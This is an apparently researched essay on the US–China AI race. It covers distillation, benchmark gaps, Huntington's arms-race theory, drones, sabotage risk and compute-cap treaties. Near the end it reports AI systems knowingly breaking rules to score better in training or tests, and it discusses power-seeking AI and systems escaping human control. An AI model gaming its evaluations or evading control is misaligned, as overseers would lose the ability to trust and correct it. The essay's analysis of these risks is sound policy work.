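Anthropic has several times reported tracing distillation to Chinese companies, according to scaling01, but nobody outside those companies knows how much it helped them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Public American models refuse many hacking requests, so a company copying them would get few useful answers to train on.

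Distillation helps a follower catch up sooner but does not easily put it ahead, because somebody else has to build the better model first. Open weights spread abilities even faster. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, any company with enough chips could start from that level without paying for the original training.

### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to reason. But it did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

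DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. In December it released V3, a general model without long reasoning, then used it as the base for R1. The researchers gave the model mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training made it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average.

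The researchers first trained R1-Zero without giving it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. They began R1's training with a small set of readable examples. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition, against 79.2 for the full version of o1.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview and about six weeks after the full o1. It published the weights and a paper describing the method, and used R1's answers to train six smaller open models. This let other developers copy in weeks what OpenAI had kept secret.

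A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people had heard that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million. Zvi points out that this figure covered only the computing for V3's training run, while people were comparing it with the entire budgets of American companies. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but the public evidence does not show how much this contributed.

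R1 also trailed o1 by more than the competition scores implied. Epoch AI gives R1 about 139 points and the full o1 about 143. DeepSeek came within a point of o1 only with an update in late May 2025, nearly six months after o1's release. OpenAI had by then announced o3, in December 2024, a month before R1 appeared, and released it in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 became the first Chinese model to score higher than o3 in January 2026.

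By Epoch AI's rule, the gap had grown to about eight months by the end of 2025. CAISI's figures suggest that it was still about eight months in April 2026 and had fallen to six by June. So the gap widened during 2025 and narrowed in the first half of 2026, although many people had expected in early 2025 that it would shrink steadily after R1.

### Why leads might stop eroding

Followers can learn only from what leaders reveal, so a company could protect its lead by not releasing its best model. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days later. If the February version was already as good as Fable 5, measures based on public models understated Anthropic's lead by more than three months. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not independently test Claude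 Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced later, because the company did not release it publicly.

But a company that holds back a model gives up sales that could pay for its next one, and a rival may release something similar in the meantime. Restricting Mythos Preview also didn't preserve its lead in hacking for long. In April it was the first model to complete a British government exercise that involves attacking a simulated company network. Kimi K3 did so in July, though in only one of ten attempts, while the best publicly released American models succeeded in six or seven.

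Companies can also release a model but limit what customers do with it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Anthropic secretly made Fable 5 perform worse for people who were trying to build competing models, but later backed away from this. Distillation is hard to block because a copier's questions can look like an ordinary customer's. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, so most of its abilities must have come from elsewhere, including earlier models that were easier to use.

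A shortage of chips could slow followers more reliably. Moonshot forecast that it would need a year or more between major models if it lost its overseas compute. Leaders are short of chips too. Anthropic stopped including Fable 5 in its subscriptions until it had more capacity.

AI that helps with AI research might do the most to make a lead last. A company with a better model could use it to write code, design experiments and build the next model sooner. That model would help even more with the one after it. A rival six months behind would do its research with weaker models.

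When AI speeds up the leader's progress, its lead in capability can grow even if the follower's lag in months does not. Suppose the leader improves by 14 points in one year and, with AI's help, 28 points in the next. If a follower repeats each step exactly six months later, it stays six months behind, but the gap grows from about 7 points to about 14. The lag grows only if the follower cannot repeat the leader's steps as quickly, for example because it has fewer chips.

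Some evidence suggests that one leader, Anthropic, was pulling away by mid-2026. Scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. But Anthropic's figure includes an estimated score for Mythos Preview and falls to 18 without it. OpenAI was improving by 14 points a year, more slowly than Z.ai.

Progress across the leading models as a group had not clearly sped up by April 2026. If Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 is right, the best score had risen about 14 points a year since the full o1's release, the same as Epoch AI's long-run trend. The index might miss some of the effect, since nobody knows whether one point always represents the same amount of research.

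Companies behind the leader also use AI to speed up their research. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, a skill that directly speeds up research. A Chinese company can use its own models, open-weight models and some American ones, so the leader's only extra help comes from how much better its best internal model is. Keeping that model unreleased prevents followers from using it too, so withholding models and using AI for research would matter more together than separately.

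### Is superiority in AI always lost?

Huntington's claim that superiority in quality is always lost has been broadly true of AI companies. Four of them held or shared first place between June 2025 and November 2026, and no model in the table led for as long as four months. Better engineers or more chips may help a company regain first place more often, but they have not enabled any company to stay there.

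The United States has kept its lead over China in AI models, although China has eventually matched each particular American ability. It matched GPT-4's abilities in fourteen months and o3's in about nine. The best model on Epoch AI's index was always American because American companies had released something better by the time China caught up.

In the shipbuilding example, too, the country with faster shipbuilding still led in each new type of ship. Chinese developers follow quickly, as Britain did with ironclads, but they have far fewer chips than their rivals, whereas Britain had more shipyards.

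A lead of a few months is also less useful than a lead of several years. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, which was long enough to build a stockpile. A country that is six months ahead in AI can benefit only if it trains its people to use the new model and connects it to existing systems before a rival has something similar, or if the model is already good enough at AI research to lengthen the lead.

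## Is competition in AI a purely qualitative race?

AI models go out of date faster than any weapon in the historical cases, so competition in AI looks like an extreme form of Huntington's race in technology. But Huntington's argument was about arms races, and most of the competitors in AI are companies that make software. Several scholars deny that their competition is an arms race.

### The dispute over the label

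Huntington's definition of an arms race requires two states or alliances to be increasing their armaments in response to each other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) objected that AI does not fit this definition because it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He expected countries to gain more in the long run from AI's civilian uses than from its military ones.

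Scharre also thought that governments were spending too little on military AI to be in a race. He relied on the political scientist Michael Wallace, who held that military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5 percent. In 2020 the US Department of Defense spent about $5 billion on AI research, or 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" among armed forces to put AI to use.

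The point about spending is a weak objection to Huntington's account, because he expected total budgets to stay roughly flat in a race in technology. Someone applying Wallace's rule could hardly detect such a race in its early years. If American military spending on AI had doubled every year for three years after 2020, it would have added only about 1.6 percentage points a year to the growth of the whole defence budget. The objection that AI is not a weapon is stronger, because Huntington's definition covers only armaments.

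In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary of their research on 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" in place of "arms race". In an arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss, but countries developing AI can also gain from working together. The competitors are networks of companies, universities and ministries, and they want wealth and status as well as security. Governments occasionally describe AI as a weapon (one Chinese document mentions "killer bees"), but more often as a key technology for the whole economy. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, an announcement from the research group, PEASEC, acknowledges that governments rarely use the opportunities for cooperation.

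The government papers that Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2017 to 2021, before the American export controls on chips. Official language has since become more military. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that military AI is "going to be a race". The White House's AI plan sets "dominance" as its goal. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (INSS, US National Defense University) finds that the American military's AI strategy deliberately combines defence, economic and geopolitical aims. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese army that wants to integrate AI throughout its forces.

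Two countries can have military AI programmes without responding to each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They also find less secrecy than in the nuclear race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and companies linked to the United States created almost all the talk of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation.

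The term "arms race" fits some of the competition in AI. The American chip controls and China's drive to make its own chips are clearly responses by one government to another, and both armed forces want AI for fighting. But the competition to release new models is mainly commercial, and the closest rivals are American companies. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes these companies as driven by profit and not building weapons. In this respect the build-up resembles the American naval expansion of the 1880s, which looked like a race but had other causes.

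A government may still treat a rival's commercial models as a military threat, because the same model can both write business software and find ways to break into an enemy's network. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race could start one, as each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. Huntington's reasoning applies to the extent that governments expect AI to determine military strength, regardless of who builds it.

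### Which of Huntington's conditions hold

Huntington expected new weapons to appear so often that no lead would last. Jennings's test for a race in technology was whether a new generation appeared about every five years. AI clearly meets this test, since developers replace their best models within months, although the chips that run the models stay useful for much longer.

Rivals must also be able to make the same invention at about the same time. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Other measures show a larger gap, but nearly all put the lag at less than a year. Copying helps keep the lag short. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies that were using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts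 to train their own models.

Arbel and Tokson also mention that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories and on practical knowledge that engineers do not write down. Huntington's condition holds for AI models because they spread easily, but it does not hold for the chips they depend on.

In the earlier arms races, slow production gave rivals time to respond. But a company that finishes training an AI model can run a vast number of copies the same day on chips it already has.

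Armed forces still need time to connect a model to their equipment and train people to use it. This delay protects a rival less reliably than slow shipbuilding did, because a government in a hurry can shorten it by skipping tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. In cyberwarfare the delay may hardly exist, because the AI already works inside computer networks.

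AI has not raised military budgets much, as Huntington expected of a qualitative race, because private companies are paying for most of the build-up.

The last condition is that specialists do most of the competing and the public stays out of it, so governments have no need to stir up hostility. Relatively few people build leading AI models, but American politicians do invoke the Chinese threat in public to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws ran advertisements warning against letting China "get the upper hand". Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which the public gives up safety rules for the sake of national strength. A race in technology can therefore lead governments to stir up hostility to win public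 support for sacrifices, as Huntington said races in numbers did with higher taxes and longer military service.

When rivals can copy and deploy quickly, a lead arrives suddenly and soon disappears. This supports Huntington's forecast of peace insofar as a country that is behind can expect to catch up. But if a few months of superiority are enough to do lasting damage, the suddenness counts against his forecast, because a government has little time to respond.

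### Cheap drones and the return of numbers

Competition in weapons that use AI may differ from competition in the models themselves. For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very advanced aircraft. But in the RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) recommend that the American military look for ways to use AI that rely on mass and deception.

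ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's reasoning about numbers. It uses Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War that measures a force's strength as

quality × number²

Suppose one side has 300 excellent autonomous fighters and the other has 950 simpler ones, each a ninth as lethal. If strength is lethality times the square of numbers, the first side's strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the second side's is 950², or 902,500. The second side wins with about 300 aircraft left. The ninefold advantage is based on the German Me 262 jet's rough superiority over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. RAND's analysts think this is probably about the largest advantage in quality a country can get over a sophisticated rival.

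A threefold advantage in numbers cancels a ninefold advantage in quality, so simpler aircraft are the better buy if each costs less than a third as much. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The uncrewed fighter needs no cockpit, and a country can store it for years without training a pilot.

The result depends on the square law, which assumes that every aircraft can fire at any of the enemy's. If the battle broke up into separate duels, the side with simpler aircraft would need nine times as many as its enemy, or 2,700. At RAND's price ratio, those 2,700 would cost almost twice as much as the 300 crewed fighters.

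Arbel and Tokson report that both sides in the war in Ukraine already use autonomous drones, which can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that wars in which great powers do not fight each other directly can serve as testing grounds for military AI, and so speed up arms races. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, uses data on strikes by the Russian Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target, to argue that armies with limited resources make more lethal choices than well-resourced Western ones.

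If autonomous drones go out of date as quickly as AI models do, a large stockpile is a poor investment. The number of drones a country's factories can make each month matters more, much as shipyards mattered more than old ships after the *Dreadnought*. A race in factory capacity would be quantitative, but it might not impose the burden that Huntington feared, because drones are cheap and do not require more conscripts.

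Scharre (2026) expects cheap drones and AI to reduce the American advantage over smaller states and armed groups, and sees the recent war with Iran as an early example. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think the same weapons could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. Drones could therefore make opponents more equal, as Huntington expected of new technology. This equality need not prevent war, since a weak state that once avoided fighting a strong one might now think it has a chance of winning.

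### Would an expected lead invite sabotage or war?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a government might not wait to see whether a rival's lead lasted if it believed the rival was about to build a superintelligence. They expected states to sabotage any rival project that threatened to give one state dominance, first by cyberattack and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They thought fear of sabotage could deter states from seeking dominance, somewhat as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

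Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat the same danger as a reason not to race. People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually assume that it would give a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would do so only if military power increased very suddenly and the winner could prevent nuclear retaliation. A rival that expected such an advantage would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, hoping to keep the war limited.

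The leader could avoid such an attack in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not understand what was coming, but then there would be no need to race them. It might keep the project secret, but the electricity, equipment and researchers would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals who can't steal the finished model and erase the lead that way have more reason to attack.

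Sabotage is far less destructive than war, so by Powell's condition for preventive war, even a modest expected shift in power could justify sabotage. But sabotage usually only delays a rival's progress. If a cyberattack delayed a project by three months, the attacker would have to keep attacking, and the victim could retaliate against the attacker's data centres.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and would be reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed country for research that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might cause similar alarm. Competition over AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips are made there.

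One reply is that leads in AI are too short to be worth a war. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line, so a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer or disable its rival. Nuclear weapons would make either extremely risky. Many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hackers could not easily disable them. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. RAND's work on deception supports this view. AI could direct swarms of decoys and fake radio traffic, and combining data from many sensors is a type of problem that no computer can be sure of solving in time.

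A second reply is that new technology spreads slowly through armies and economies. Katzke and Futerman agree that if AI improved military power only gradually, other countries could keep up and no one would gain a decisive advantage. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how quickly AI would improve military power.

AI that did AI research could weaken both replies. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a country six months ahead would have a lead equivalent to five years of ordinary progress, longer than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would go so fast, because returns to research usually diminish and progress would still depend on hardware and electricity. Factories and armed forces would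 also slow progress down. But cyberattacks need no new factories, so a brief lead could become dangerous in cyberwarfare first.

### Capping compute and leaving methods free

Huntington advised governments to limit the number of weapons but leave invention unrestricted. The closest equivalent for AI would be a treaty that capped training compute but allowed any research into better methods.

Katzke and Futerman think governments could agree on restraint if each trusted the other. In their example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other state did.) Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Restraint is then worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one in nine. If racing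 alone were worth 9, p would have to be above one half. If it were worth 10 or more, restraint would not be better even if the other state were certain to hold back. Governments that expect to control a superintelligence and use it safely will be the hardest to persuade, because they will put the highest value on racing alone.

A cap on compute would be easier to check than a ban on ideas, because large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity. At recent rates, training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make each unit 2.8 times as useful, so effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If a treaty froze training compute and methods kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would grow only 2.8-fold a year. A thousandfold increase would then take more than six and a half years instead of about two and a half.

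The delay might be longer, because researchers need compute to test new methods and some methods work best at large scale. It might be shorter, because a cap would give companies a stronger reason to look for efficient methods. Arbel and Tokson think pressure to use compute efficiently has already pushed Chinese developers toward such methods. This supports Huntington's prediction that limiting numbers moves competition into technology.

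It is much less clear that this would be safer. A cap would reduce the American advantage in chips and probably make the two countries more equal. But satellites cannot detect a better training method, so each government would know less about how close the other was to a breakthrough. A country that left the treaty after five years could apply all the new methods to its existing chips at once, the kind of sudden change that makes preventive war more tempting to a rival. A cap on training alone would also let countries run as many copies of their models as they liked, much as SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads.

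The cap would also become harder to enforce. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. After five years of improvement at the recent rate, a training run that now needs 45,000 H100 chips for a year would need about 250, so few that a government could easily overlook them.

### The case for limiting research

Huntington judged arms races by whether they ended in war, but an AI race could end badly even without one. The main danger is that people lose control of a very capable system. Rendall and colleagues point to existing AI systems that knowingly broke rules to score better in training or testing. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 percent or more.

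Katzke and Futerman show why a government might accept this risk. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if they hold back. If they regard the two outcomes as equally disastrous, they will go ahead, although the 10 percent risk falls on everyone in the world. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise feared that officials would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

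AI could also make wars harder to stop. Scharre compares this danger to automated share trading, where computers reacting to one another have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can impose a similar pause on two armies. Abiri adds that AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could use it to seize power in their own country.

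These hazards come from AI's capabilities, whether developers achieve them with more chips or better methods. A treaty that left all research unrestricted would delay the hazards but not remove them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for the opposite approach, in which the United States would build a large lead and then "cash in" part of it to make superintelligence safe. Chinese models are perhaps four to eight months behind, so the United States could gain only a few months for extra safety work this way. It would also have to keep China from attacking in the meantime.

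A single developer willing to ignore limits on research could undo the restraint of all the others. Some measures do not depend on everyone complying, such as sharing methods for making AI safe. Each country has a reason to share them because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

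The strongest candidate for a limit agreed between governments is AI that carries out AI research with little human involvement. It could make a short lead decisive and could leave people too little time to notice that a system was escaping their control. For now, such research would probably need large data centres to run many copies of a model and test the ideas they generate, and inspectors could look for those data centres. Governments would have to agree on the limit before better methods made the data centres unnecessary.
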